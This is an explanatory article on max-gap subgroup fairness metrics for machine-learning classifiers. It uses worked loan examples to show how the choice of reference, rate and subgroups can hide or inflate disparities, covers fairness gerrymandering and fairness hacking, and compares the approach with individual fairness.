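# Max-Gap Subgroup Fairness Metrics: What They Measure, How They Can Be Gamed, and Why They Are Hard to Estimate

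## What does a max-gap fairness metric measure?

A max-gap fairness metric summarises how unevenly a decision rule treats the groups in a population. An analyst picks a rate, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, and calculates it for each group on a specified list. The metric is the largest difference between a group's rate and a reference, usually the rate for the whole population. It is zero when every listed group has the same rate as the reference. Researchers apply these metrics to machine-learning models in hiring, lending, policing and healthcare, where a model can be accurate overall and still work much worse for some people than for others.

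A max-gap fairness metric applies to a classifier, a rule or model that gives each person a yes or no decision. The classifier's selection rate in a group is the share of that group that receives the positive decision. Often each person also has a true label, the fact that the decision should track, such as whether a loan applicant would repay. Comparing decisions with true labels shows the classifier's mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative true label whom the classifier marks positive. The true positive rate is the share of people with a positive true label whom it marks positive, and the false negative rate is the share of that same group whom it marks negative.

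A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that an analyst uses to group people for a fairness check. A subgroup is a set of people who share given values of one or more protected attributes. A subgroup defined by two or more attributes, such as Black women over 50, is intersectional.

Group fairness requires a chosen rate to be the same in every group. When that rate is the selection rate, the requirement is called statistical parity or demographic parity. Equal error rates have several names, which can cause confusion. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) note in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that such definitions are appealing because they can be checked without assuming anything about the underlying population. The main rival, individual fairness, requires similar people to be treated similarly, so someone has to define what counts as similar.

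Group rates are almost never exactly equal in practice, so a fairness metric needs to measure how far a classifier is from equality. For two groups, one can subtract one rate from the other, but thirty rates are hard to judge by eye on a bar chart, especially for someone choosing among hundreds of candidate models. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) call a formula that reduces a list of group rates to one number a "meta-metric". The max-gap metric is one of several meta-metrics.

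### The definition, on three groups

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. They fall into three groups, A, B and C, with population shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Gap from 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| B | 300 | 120 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| C | 200 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| All | 1,000 | 410 | 0.41 | |

The population rate is 0.41, the largest distance from it belongs to group C, and the max gap is therefore 0.21.

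Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, give the general form. It has three ingredients. A "quality of service" function L takes one person's record Z and returns 0 or 1. A distribution P fixes which people enter the calculation. A list of weights w, one for each group g in the collection 𝒢 and adding up to 1, fixes how much each group contributes to the reference. The average quality of service is then

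$$\overline{L}(w) = \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} w_g \, \mathbb{E}_P[L(Z) \mid G = g],$$

which is the weighted mean of the group rates. The gap of a group is its distance from that mean,

$$\Delta(g) = \left| \, \mathbb{E}_P[L(Z) \mid G = g] - \overline{L}(w) \, \right|,$$

and the metric is the largest gap over all groups, $\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \Delta(g)$.

In the loan example, L is 1 for anyone selected, P covers all applicants, and the weights are the population shares, so the overall selection rate is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.41.

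The result depends on the weights, which the auditor chooses. An auditor who gives all three groups equal weight gets a reference of (0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.367. Group C is still furthest from the reference, but its gap shrinks to 0.167 even though the decisions have not changed. Lum and colleagues use this unweighted mean in their formulas, so two analysts can both report the "largest deviation from the average" for the same classifier and get values that differ by a fifth.

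Both references are valid, but they mean different things. The share-weighted reference is the selection rate a randomly drawn applicant faces. The equal-weight reference keeps big groups from dominating the standard, but it depends on how the analyst draws the groups. For example, splitting group A into two halves, each with a selection rate of 0.50, raises the equal-weight reference from 0.367 to 0.40 and the max gap from 0.167 to 0.20, while the share-weighted reference stays at 0.41.

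Share weighting has a quirk too. A large group pulls the reference towards itself, so its own gap comes out small: a group's gap equals its distance from everybody else's rate, times the share of the population outside the group. Group A's rate is 0.18 above that of the other applicants taken together, and since half the population is in A, its gap is only 0.09. For C the distance is about 0.26, and four fifths of it survives. (Weighting the reference is a separate matter from weighting the gaps themselves by group size, as Kearns and colleagues do; a later section takes that up.)

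### Which rate goes in

The same formula gives different fairness checks depending on L and P. If P includes everyone and L marks a positive decision, the formula gives the largest violation of statistical parity. If L stays the same but P includes only people whose true label is negative, the group rates are false positive rates.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues and Kearns and colleagues both use "equal opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates. Most authors use the phrase differently. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined it as equal true positive rates. For example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the guide to Fairlearn, an open-source software library for measuring fairness, uses the same definition. The two definitions coincide if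 one swaps the labels so that "positive" means the bad outcome, as it does when a model predicts reoffending. Under a fixed labelling, they can produce quite different results.

To see how different, add true labels to the example. Half the 1,000 applicants would repay, unevenly spread over the groups.

| Group | Would not repay | Of these, selected | False positive rate | Would repay | Of these, selected | True positive rate |
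|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 40 | 0.20 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 |
| B | 150 | 15 | 0.10 | 150 | 105 | 0.70 |
| C | 150 | 15 | 0.10 | 50 | 25 | 0.50 |
| All | 500 | 70 | 0.14 | 500 | 340 | 0.68 |

The max gap in false positive rates is 0.06 and comes from group A, whose bad risks get loans more easily than any other group's. The max gap in true positive rates is 0.18 and comes from group C, whose good risks get loans less often. An auditor who reads "equal opportunity: 0.06" and assumes it refers to true positive rates, as Hardt and colleagues define the term, will miss the larger gap. Because the gap is an absolute difference, the group with the largest gap may be one that is treated unusually well, as group A is here.

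The reference equals the overall false positive rate of 0.14 only if each group's weight is its share of the people who would not repay (0.4, 0.3 and 0.3). Using population shares instead, which is an easy mistake, gives a reference of 0.15 and puts all three groups exactly 0.05 away from it.

The choice between selection rates and error rates is partly a moral one. Hardt and colleagues object that statistical parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in their true labels. A perfect classifier would select 60% of group A, 50% of B and 25% of C, a larger max gap in selection rate than the flawed classifier's 0.21, although its gaps in both error rates would be zero. They also object that a lender could select carefully in one group and carelessly in another and still match the percentages. Error rates, however, are reliable only if the true labels are. If past discrimination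 shaped the record of who "repaid" or who "reoffended", equal error rates measured against that record are weak evidence of fairness. Fairlearn's guide suggests statistical parity when the data are known to contain biases.

### Differences, ratios and the overall mean

Three versions of the summary are in common use. On the selection rates of the loan example they come out as follows.

| Summary | What it compares | Value |
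|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation from the mean | The most unusual group with the population | 0.21 |
| Maximum minus minimum | The best-treated group with the worst-treated | 0.30 |
| Minimum divided by maximum | The same two groups, in proportion | 0.40 |

The first two are closely related. The max gap can never exceed the max-min difference, because the mean lies between the extremes. Fairlearn's *Mitigation* guide also notes that if every group is within some bound of the mean, no two groups can differ by more than twice that bound. So with a max gap of 0.21, no two groups can differ by more than 0.42, and here the largest difference is 0.30.

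These definitions are easy to mix up in practice. Fairlearn's function for the "demographic parity difference" returns the max-min difference by default and the largest deviation from the overall rate if the user sets an option, so it can return either 0.30 or 0.21 on the same data. Recent research often uses the pairwise version. For example, *APFEx* (2025), which presents a method for training models that are fair across intersectional groups, reports the largest difference between any two groups in selection rate and in true positive rate.

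A ratio can show a large disparity even when the difference is small. Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, proposed computing any existing metric for every intersectional subgroup, then dividing the smallest value by the largest, so that 1 means perfect equality. Lum and colleagues list the inverse ratio, in which disparities are above 1. In a 2021 case study, Ghosh and colleagues applied their ratio to a model that predicts who passes the American bar exam. The false negative rate, the share of actual passers whom the model marked as failing, ranged from 0.0024 for Asian women to 0.0653 for Black men. The difference is only about six percentage points, but the ratio is 0.037, close to the worst possible value of 0. Lum and colleagues showed the following year that metrics based on extremes tend to overstate disparities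 when some groups are small, so these figures need an error margin, which the case study does not give.

Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) show in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* that one minus the ratio equals the difference divided by the larger of the two rates. In the loan example, 1 − 0.40 = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. When both rates are small, this division makes the disparity much larger. False positive rates of 0.02 and 0.01 differ by only 0.01, but one is twice the other. Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference. They also asked five sets of authors who had used one of the two metrics in training why they chose it, and all five had used the difference because earlier papers did.

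Their recommendation is sound for rare errors, but the ratio depends on whether one counts approvals or rejections. In the loan example, the ratio is 0.40 for approval rates and 0.625 for rejection rates, which are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80. The difference is 0.30 either way. A single group with a rate of zero also makes the ratio zero, however close together the other groups' rates are.

Under the "four-fifths rule" of US federal employment practice, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 counts as initial evidence of discrimination in hiring. Fairlearn's guide warns that the threshold has no validity outside that setting. Its legal standing within hiring is now in doubt too. In June 2026 the US Department of Justice announced, in *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution*, that it considers the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on unequal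 hiring outcomes unconstitutional. The commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

### Why take the maximum?

An average of the gaps would use more of the data and depend less on any one group. But it can fall when a badly treated group gets smaller, even if the people in that group are treated no better. In the loan example, the average gap weighted by population share is 0.09. If group C shrinks from 20% of the population to 2%, group A grows by the same amount, and all three selection rates stay the same, the average gap falls to 0.049. The max gap rises from 0.21 to 0.264.

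A cap on the largest gap limits the gap for every group in the collection, since the maximum is below 0.05 only if every group's gap is. If only the average is capped at 0.05, some groups can still have larger gaps. Ghosh and colleagues argue for the maximum by drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, who judged an arrangement by how the worst-off fare under it.

Strictly, though, Rawls's principle supports a slightly different metric, because a max-gap metric measures inequality between groups and not how well any group is served. The bank could bring the max gap to zero by cutting the selection rates of A and B to 0.20, which would help nobody in group C. *M$^2$FGB* (2025), a paper on training models for subgroup fairness, criticises the assumption behind disparity metrics that closer rates are necessarily better. It instead scores a model by the level of its worst-off group, such as the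 lowest accuracy in any group. Cutting the rates of A and B would not improve that kind of score.

The other drawback of a maximum is that it depends on one group, often a small one with a noisy rate. Some authors have therefore gone back to averaging. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) averages the part of each disparity that sampling noise cannot plausibly explain over all audited subgroups. This removes much of the noise but brings back the dilution. An excess of 0.21 in one of a thousand otherwise equal subgroups moves the mean by only 0.00021.

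### How many subgroups there are

Intersectional subgroups quickly become too numerous to check by hand. The number of full combinations is the product of the number of values each protected attribute can take. The bar exam study had four racial categories and two genders, which give eight subgroups. Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the count, and 18 such attributes alone give 2¹⁸ = 262,144 subgroups. Kearns and colleagues worked with 18 protected attributes in their 2018 experiment.

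That figure covers only people described on all 18 attributes at once. Including broader groups such as "women" or "Black women" raises the count to 3¹⁸, about 387 million, because each attribute then has three settings (yes, no, or left open). Attributes like age have no natural number of values, so the analyst has to divide them into bands, and finer bands mean more subgroups. Ghosh and colleagues concede that their scheme also cannot represent partial membership, such as that of a person who identifies as multiracial.

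Splitting groups into smaller ones cannot lower the true max gap if the reference is the population rate. A group's rate is an average of the rates of its parts, so at least one part must be at least as far from the reference as the whole group is. Suppose group C consists of two halves with selection rates of 0.10 and 0.30. Splitting C raises the max gap from 0.21 to 0.31, even though the same people receive the same 410 loans. A max gap therefore means little without the list of groups used to compute it, and two models' max gaps are comparable only if their lists match.

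Many reports understandably compare far fewer than all the subgroups. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) defines the largest difference in true positive rate over all 2ᵐ combinations of m attributes, but reports gaps for only one attribute at a time, as it acknowledges. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) objects to max-min comparisons because they require evaluating every subgroup and suffer from sparse data. For example, if a million people are divided among 262,144 subgroups, the average subgroup has fewer than four members.

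## How can a model pass a fairness check and still treat a subgroup badly?

An auditor can compare men with women, and Black people with white people, without checking how a model treats Black women. Kearns and colleagues give an example of what such an auditor can miss. A population is half Black and half white, and each race is half male and half female. A classifier accepts Black men and white women and rejects everyone else.

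| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so the max gap over those four groups is zero. The max gap over the four intersections of race and sex is 0.5, the largest possible when the overall acceptance rate is 0.5. The same happens with error rates. If half the people in every intersection have a positive true label, the false positive rate is 50% for each race and each sex, but either 0% or 100% in every intersection.

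Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party. A gerrymandered classifier looks fair on the groups someone checks but treats an unchecked subgroup very differently. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) had described the same weakness as "subset targeting". In its example, an advertiser shows an ad to members of a protected group who probably want the product, and to outsiders who almost certainly do not. Both groups see the ad equally often, but most people who click on it belong to the protected group.

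The race and sex example looks contrived, because its four cells are equal in size and its decisions are all-or-nothing. Neither feature is necessary. Here are 1,000 applicants in unequal cells:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 150 | 0.375 |
| White women | 300 | 200 | 0.667 |
| Black men | 200 | 150 | 0.75 |
| Black women | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The selection rate is again exactly 0.5 for white people, Black people, men and women, but no Black women are selected. Compared with an even split, Black women and white men each have 50 too few people selected, while Black men and white women each have 50 too many, so the differences cancel out within each race and each gender.

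### More attributes

A classifier that passes a check on every pair of attributes can still treat a subgroup defined by three attributes badly, and the same problem recurs with larger combinations. Suppose a population has d independent yes-or-no attributes, each equal to 1 for half the people, and a classifier accepts a person when an even number of that person's attributes equal 1. With two attributes, where 1 means "Black" for the first and "male" for the second, this is the example of Kearns and colleagues, in which the classifier accepts Black men, who have two 1s, and white women, who have none.

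Every group whose definition fixes fewer than d attributes has a selection rate of exactly 1/2. The profiles in such a group can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in one attribute that the definition leaves open. One profile in each pair then has an even number of 1s and is accepted, while the other has an odd number and is rejected. All profiles are equally common, so the classifier accepts half the group. When the definition fixes all d attributes, the group contains only one profile, so the rate is 0 or 1.

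With 18 attributes, 3¹⁸ − 2¹⁸ = 387,158,345 groups (counting the whole population as one) have a gap of zero, and the remaining 262,144 have a gap of 0.5. An auditor could check all 387 million broader groups and find nothing wrong. This can also happen when the cells differ in size, as long as none is empty. If every cell is shifted from an even split by the same number of people, up for cells with an even number of the attributes and down for cells with an odd number, the errors cancel in every broader group.

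### When single-attribute checks are enough

*Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) points out that equal rates in all the intersections guarantee equal rates on each single attribute, since each broad group is made up of intersections. It also gives a counterexample to the converse in which no differences cancel out. There are three yes-or-no attributes, and half the population has a positive outcome. For each attribute, the rate of positive outcomes is 0.6 among people who have it and 0.4 among those who don't. The attributes are independent of each other, both in the population and among people with a positive outcome.

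Under these conditions, each attribute multiplies the rate by 1.2 for people who have it and by 0.8 for people who don't. People with all three have a rate of 0.5 × 1.2³ = 0.864, and people with none have 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.256. An auditor who looks at one attribute at a time finds a max gap of 0.1, which would pass a tolerance of 0.1, but the max gap over the full intersections is 0.364 because the disparities compound.

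The cancelling kind of gerrymandering can occur even when the attributes are independent. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) derives a direct link between single-attribute and intersectional unfairness, but only for attributes that are independent both in the population and among people who receive the same decision. In the race and sex example, the attributes are independent in the population but not among accepted people, because every accepted Black person is a man. If both conditions hold, zero gaps on the single attributes imply zero gaps on the intersections. However, checking the second condition requires counts of decisions by intersection, and an auditor who has those can measure the intersectional gaps directly.

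### Choosing the groups instead of the decisions

So far the groups were fixed, and the classifier passed the check because of how they were drawn. Someone can also start with a fixed classifier and choose groups that let it pass.

Merging is the simplest way to do it. Since splitting a group cannot lower the max gap against the population rate, merging two groups cannot raise it, and a little algebra shows when it lowers it. Take two groups g and h with no members in common, population shares p_g and p_h, and rates r_g and r_h. The merged group's rate is a weighted average of the two,

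$$r = \lambda r_g + (1-\lambda) r_h, \qquad \lambda = \frac{p_g}{p_g + p_h}.$$

If r₀ is the population rate, the triangle inequality gives

$$|r - r_0| \;\le\; \lambda\,|r_g - r_0| + (1-\lambda)\,|r_h - r_0| \;\le\; \max\big(|r_g - r_0|,\ |r_h - r_0|\big).$$

For false positive rates, the shares are again calculated among people with a negative label. Dwork and colleagues use a more general version of the first inequality, which covers decisions with more than two outcomes. The merged gap is smallest when the two rates lie on opposite sides of r₀, and it is zero if the surplus of people selected in one group equals the shortfall in the other.

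Suppose a lender approves 400 of 1,000 applicants, favouring people in their thirties and forties.

| Age band | Applicants | Approved | Rate | Gap from 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 250 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 30–39 | 250 | 150 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 40–49 | 250 | 150 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 50 and over | 250 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Now the lender reports two bands instead of four.

| Age band | Applicants | Approved | Rate | Gap from 0.40 |
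|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 500 | 200 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 40 and over | 500 | 200 | 0.40 | 0 |

The same 400 people get loans, but the max gap has dropped from 0.20 to zero because each new band combines a favoured group with a disfavoured one. A cut at 40 doesn't look suspicious, and there is no standard set of bands to compare it with. *Fair Enough?* (2023) lists as an open problem whether each year of age should be its own group or three classes, such as under 30, 30 to 60 and over 60, are enough, and how developers should pick the thresholds.

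Badly placed boundaries can also affect what a model learns. *Fair Forests* (2017) compared decision trees trained for fairness at a single cut, age 25, with trees trained for fairness on age as a number. The trees trained on age as a number were fairer across all possible cuts than the single-cut trees were even at 25. The paper's explanation is that a single cut leaves room for discrimination just beside it, such as among people aged 21 to 24 or 26 to 30, and that this discrimination carries over to new data. For random forests, which combine many trees, the two approaches performed equally well.

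More recently, Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, trained a model on 84,602 face images of women to predict whether annotators had labelled the person "attractive", a label they chose for illustration because it is known to be biased. They measured how far each skin-tone group's rate was from the population rate. With a default division into four groups, made by one cut on lightness and one on hue, one group had a gap close to zero. When an algorithm redrew the boundaries to bring out the differences, the corresponding group's rate was about 0.2 below the population's.

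An algorithm that searches for boundaries with large disparities will tend to find some by chance, so the 0.2 might be partly luck. Shilova and colleagues therefore tested the redrawn boundaries on a second collection of 26,906 faces, and the boundaries again separated the groups more sharply than the default ones did. They also tried to repair the model group by group. Repairs based on the six categories of the Fitzpatrick scale, a standard classification of skin tone, reduced a measure of dependence between predictions and skin tone from 0.126 to 0.095. Repairs based on the redrawn groups reduced it to 0.039, at almost the same accuracy. A repair that only adjusts differences between groups doesn't remove disparities within them.

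The argument that merging groups cannot raise the max gap assumes that the reference rate stays fixed and that the gaps are not weighted by group size. If the reference is the unweighted mean of the group rates, merging can raise the max gap. For example, four groups with rates of 0, 0, 1 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a max gap of 0.5. Merging the first two leaves rates of 0, 1 and 1, which raises both the mean and the max gap to 0.667.

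When a metric weights groups by size, merging cells can also expose a broad disadvantage that looks minor in each cell. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) compares a group's share of one population, such as the people accepted, with its share of another, such as the people rejected. These differences add up when groups merge. If women are split into four cells, and each cell's share of the rejected is 5 percentage points higher than its share of the accepted, then the share for women as a whole is 20 points higher. Differences in opposite directions still cancel.

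### Other choices that hide a gap

An auditor can lower the reported maximum in several other ways without changing any decision. The first two rows below use the 1,000 applicants sorted by race and sex, and the last two use the earlier loan example with groups A, B and C.

| Choice | Max gap before | Max gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Leave sex off the list of attributes | 0.50 | 0 |
| Drop groups with fewer than 25 people in a test sample of 200 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
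| Measure from the unweighted mean of the groups, not the population rate | 0.21 | 0.167 |
| Report false positive rates instead of true positive rates | 0.18 | 0.06 |

All four can be reasonable. A test sample of 200 would contain about 20 Black women, too few to estimate a rate precisely. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) excludes groups with fewer than 25 labelled test cases and takes its maximum over the rest. But here that rule removes the group with the largest gap, and a reader who sees only "0.25" cannot know that.

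Meding and Hagendorff (2023) call the deliberate use of such choices "fairness hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until a result looks statistically significant. They distinguish two forms: adding or removing attributes under one metric, and switching between metrics for one attribute. To demonstrate the second, they trained a model on a US survey of medical spending to predict how much healthcare people use, then computed 12 fairness metrics for race. Four pointed to bias against white people and eight to bias against Black people. A developer could therefore support either claim by reporting a single metric.

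An absolute gap makes this harder to notice because it omits the direction of the difference. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) uses the largest signed difference over all pairs of groups, which shows which group in the pair has the higher rate. This measure needs no reference rate, but the auditor still has to choose the groups and the rate to compare.

### Groups defined after the fact

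Choosing groups freely can also make a decent model look very unfair. Kearns and colleagues observe that one could call any imperfect classifier unfair to a group made up of the people it misclassified.

In the loan example, 70 of the 500 people who would not repay got a loan anyway, a false positive rate of 0.14. If we define a group as exactly those 70 people, its false positive rate is 1 and the gap is 0.86. A model that made only one such mistake in 10,000 would have a gap of 0.9999, so by this measure a model looks worse the fewer mistakes it makes. A gap in selection rates can appear even without mistakes. The 590 rejected applicants, taken as a group, have a selection rate of zero, and only a classifier that accepts everyone or no one could avoid such a gap.

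Such a gap shows only that the model made errors, or made decisions at all. Kearns and colleagues compare it to overfitting, where a model fits the noise in its training data. They restrict the groups to a structured collection defined on the protected attributes, such as all combinations of race, sex and age band. An auditor may still search that collection for the worst case, because the collection does not depend on whom the model got wrong. The restriction weakens as the attributes get finer. If date of birth and postcode both count as protected attributes, many combinations describe a single person, and the collection again contains something close to "the people the model got wrong".

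A milder version of the same abuse is choosing among existing attributes after seeing the results. Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and a classifier that was right 75% of the time, regardless of a person's attributes. By chance, some attributes showed a large difference in error rate and others showed none, so both an accuser and a defender of the classifier could find attributes to support their case. Meding and Hagendorff recommend fixing the attributes before looking at the data and labelling anything found later as exploratory. A disparity found later may still be real, and an auditor can check it on fresh data.

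### Deliberate and accidental gerrymandering

Fairness gerrymandering can be "intentional or inadvertent", according to Kearns and colleagues, who found similar violations in models trained on real data with standard methods. It could arise inadvertently when a developer looks for the most accurate model whose selection rates are equal by race and by sex. Those constraints still allow selection rates to differ among the four intersections of race and sex, provided the differences cancel out within each race and each sex. Training may therefore produce a model with such differences if it is the most accurate one that meets the constraints.

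*Locally Fair Partitioning* (2021), a paper on redistricting, makes a similar distinction between artificial gerrymandering and the "natural" kind, in which the way voters are spread out prevents any map from representing every group.

Groups can also be chosen with no intent to game the metric. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) sorts ages from 17 to 80 into six bands, partly so that each band has enough people in it. That is a sound statistical reason, but averaging over a band could still hide a disparity within it.

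A firm can pass a check on the share of each group it selects and still harm a minority, and the outcome often looks the same whether or not the harm is intended. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that deliberately selects unqualified members of a minority to build up a bad record for the group and justify rejecting it later. A careless firm that picks members of the minority at random, while choosing everyone else on merit, also damages the group's record.

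The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, shows how hard it is to infer intent from a choice of metric. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white defendants who did not reoffend to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both comparisons can be correct, but when the groups reoffend at different overall rates, a useful score cannot in general satisfy both standards. Meding and Hagendorff use the case to illustrate competing metrics but do not accuse either side of fairness hacking. Showing intent requires other evidence, such as a record of which groupings and metrics someone tried before publishing one. Meding and Hagendorff suggest registering the groupings and metrics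 in advance, which would make later changes visible.

### Does individual fairness avoid the problem?

A natural reply is that the fault lies with groups as such, and that fairness should apply to individuals. Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness partly for this reason. It starts from a distance d(x, y) that expresses how different two people are for the task at hand. The classifier may use chance, and M(x) is the probability that it accepts person x. It is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

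$$|M(x) - M(y)| \le d(x, y).$$

This rules out the race and sex example, provided the distance ignores race. A Black man and a white man with the same finances are then at distance zero, but the classifier accepts one with probability 1 and the other with probability 0.

However, individual fairness can allow large gaps between groups. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest difference it permits between two groups' acceptance rates equals their "earthmover distance" (when the distance d never exceeds 1). This is the smallest average distance one would have to move the members of one group to make them match the other. Individual fairness therefore guarantees similar rates only for groups with similar members.

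In one of their examples, 100 out of 1,000 people belong to a minority, and everyone falls into one of two clusters by credit score. The low-score cluster contains 90 of the minority members and 90 of the other 900 people. A lender offers good terms only to the high-score cluster. This is individually fair because the clusters are far apart under d, but only 10% of the minority get the good terms, compared with 90% of everyone else. The overall rate is 82%, so the minority's gap is 0.72.

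This gap could reflect real differences in creditworthiness, but individual fairness also allows disparities that don't, as Räz (2023) shows in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*. He starts with an individually fair predictor and changes its scores without moving any two people's scores further apart, so the new predictor must also be individually fair. The harm comes from choosing to change scores in a range where one group is overrepresented.

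In this example, groups a and b have 100 people each. The scores are chances of acceptance, and the target range is 0.4 to 0.5.

| Original score | After contraction | After folding | People in a | People in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 | 0 |

Both groups start with an average score of 0.47. The contraction lowers every score in the target range to 0.4, lowers scores above it by 0.1, and leaves scores below it unchanged. No two people's scores end up further apart, but group a's average falls to 0.39 and group b's only to 0.43, because more of group a's members were in the range. Räz proves that group a's average falls at least as much as group b's whenever the two groups have equal shares above the range and group a is at least as dense as group b throughout it. Group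 a's average falls strictly more if group a is denser over some stretch of the range.

His second method, folding, reverses the order of scores inside the range and lowers everyone above it by twice the range's width. This doubles the difference between the groups, whose averages become 0.31 and 0.39. It also puts the 60 members of group a who had scored 0.50 below the 60 members of group b who had scored 0.35. An auditor can detect folding by comparing the new ranking with the old one. Contraction never reverses anyone's order, and Räz notes that it could happen innocently, for instance when a developer sorts scores into risk bands.

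Räz's other argument is about the distance, d. Suppose the data identify each person uniquely, and d is 1 for any two different people. No two acceptance probabilities can differ by more than 1, so every classifier counts as individually fair, including one that accepts only Black men and white women. Dwork and colleagues would reply that choosing the distance is the main moral decision, and that a regulator or civil rights organisation should propose it in public. That is a reasonable answer to the extreme case, but it shifts the dispute from which groups to compare to which people count as similar.

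Despite these results, individual fairness with a sensible distance measure still prevents the cruder forms of subset targeting. Räz's manipulations require groups with different score distributions, and they also lower the scores of some people outside the targeted group. In the example, they create a difference of 0.04 or 0.08, whereas group checks can miss total exclusion. Räz recommends combining individual fairness with group requirements.

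Requiring both statistical parity and individual fairness can reduce accuracy. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) studies the predictor with the smallest squared error among those that satisfy statistical parity. It proves that this predictor violates individual fairness, which limits the difference between two people's scores to the distance d between them. The proof rests on two assumptions, one of which is that the original predictions did not already satisfy parity. The predictor still violates individual fairness if the limit is loosened to any fixed multiple of d. Less accurate predictors can satisfy both requirements, and one that gives everybody the same score always does.

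Dwork and colleagues offer a compromise for two groups whose members differ a lot. They require nearly equal rates between the groups and similar treatment of similar people within each group, and relax the similarity condition only for pairs with one person from each group. This prevents an advertiser from singling out a subset of the protected group whose members are close to the rest of that group under the distance metric d. But the guarantee of equal rates covers only the two groups named at the start, so someone still has to choose them.

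## Which subgroups should count, and should small ones count less?

The max gap is almost useless if an auditor avoids choosing groups by counting every possible set of people as one, because the rejected applicants then count as a group, as in the loan example. If a deterministic classifier selects a share s of the population, the people it rejects have a gap of s and the people it selects have a gap of 1 − s. No group can have a gap larger than the bigger of these, so the max gap depends only on how many people the classifier selects, not on which people. A lender that approves 41% of applicants has a max gap of 0.59 whether it decides by repayment history or by race.

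Weighting the gaps by group size doesn't help, because the rejected group's share times its gap is s(1 − s), which again depends only on s. Kearns and colleagues also raise a statistical objection to Zhang and Neill's 2016 attempt to audit all possible subgroups. With that many comparisons, some large gaps will turn up by chance.

The auditor therefore needs a limited collection of subgroups, such as the structured collections that Kearns and colleagues define on the protected attributes. Each collection is a set of yes-or-no rules, where a rule g takes a person's protected attributes x and returns 1 if the person belongs to the group.

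### Structured collections

The simplest collection is a fixed list, such as each race and each sex. Anyone can read and debate it, but it allows gerrymandering in the intersections. Listing every full combination of the attributes prevents this but leaves most groups empty or nearly empty. The Communities and Crime dataset, which Kearns and colleagues used in 2018, covers 1,994 US communities and has 18 protected attributes. In *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found only 1,180 of the 262,144 possible combinations in the data, and 1,175 of those contain at most 1% of the records.

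Conjunctions also include the broader groups, because a conjunction joins conditions with "and" and leaves the other attributes open, as in "women" or "Black women over 50". Kearns and colleagues cite Facebook's hate-speech policy, as ProPublica reported it in 2017, as a real example. The policy protected groups defined by race, sex, religious affiliation and several other attributes, or by any combination of them.

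A linear threshold rule gives points for each attribute and puts a person in the group if their total reaches a cut-off. An example is "at least two of the following: over 60, disabled, born abroad", which no single conjunction can express. Threshold rules suit disadvantages that add up. Every conjunction is also a threshold rule, since "Black, female and over 50" means scoring three out of three. But the points can be any numbers, so the group with the largest gap may be one that nobody would recognise as a social group.

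These collections differ in how flexibly they can pick people out, and the VC dimension measures that flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of people for which, whichever of them the auditor marks, some group in the collection includes everyone marked and no one else in the set.

The VC dimension of conjunctions on 18 yes-or-no attributes is 18. Conjunctions can pick out every subset of 18 people if each person lacks exactly one attribute, a different one for each person. Requiring an attribute then excludes only the person who lacks it, so a conjunction can leave out any set of people by requiring the attributes they lack.

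| Collection on 18 yes-or-no attributes | Number of groups | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Single attributes | 36 | 5 |
| Full combinations | 262,144 | 1 |
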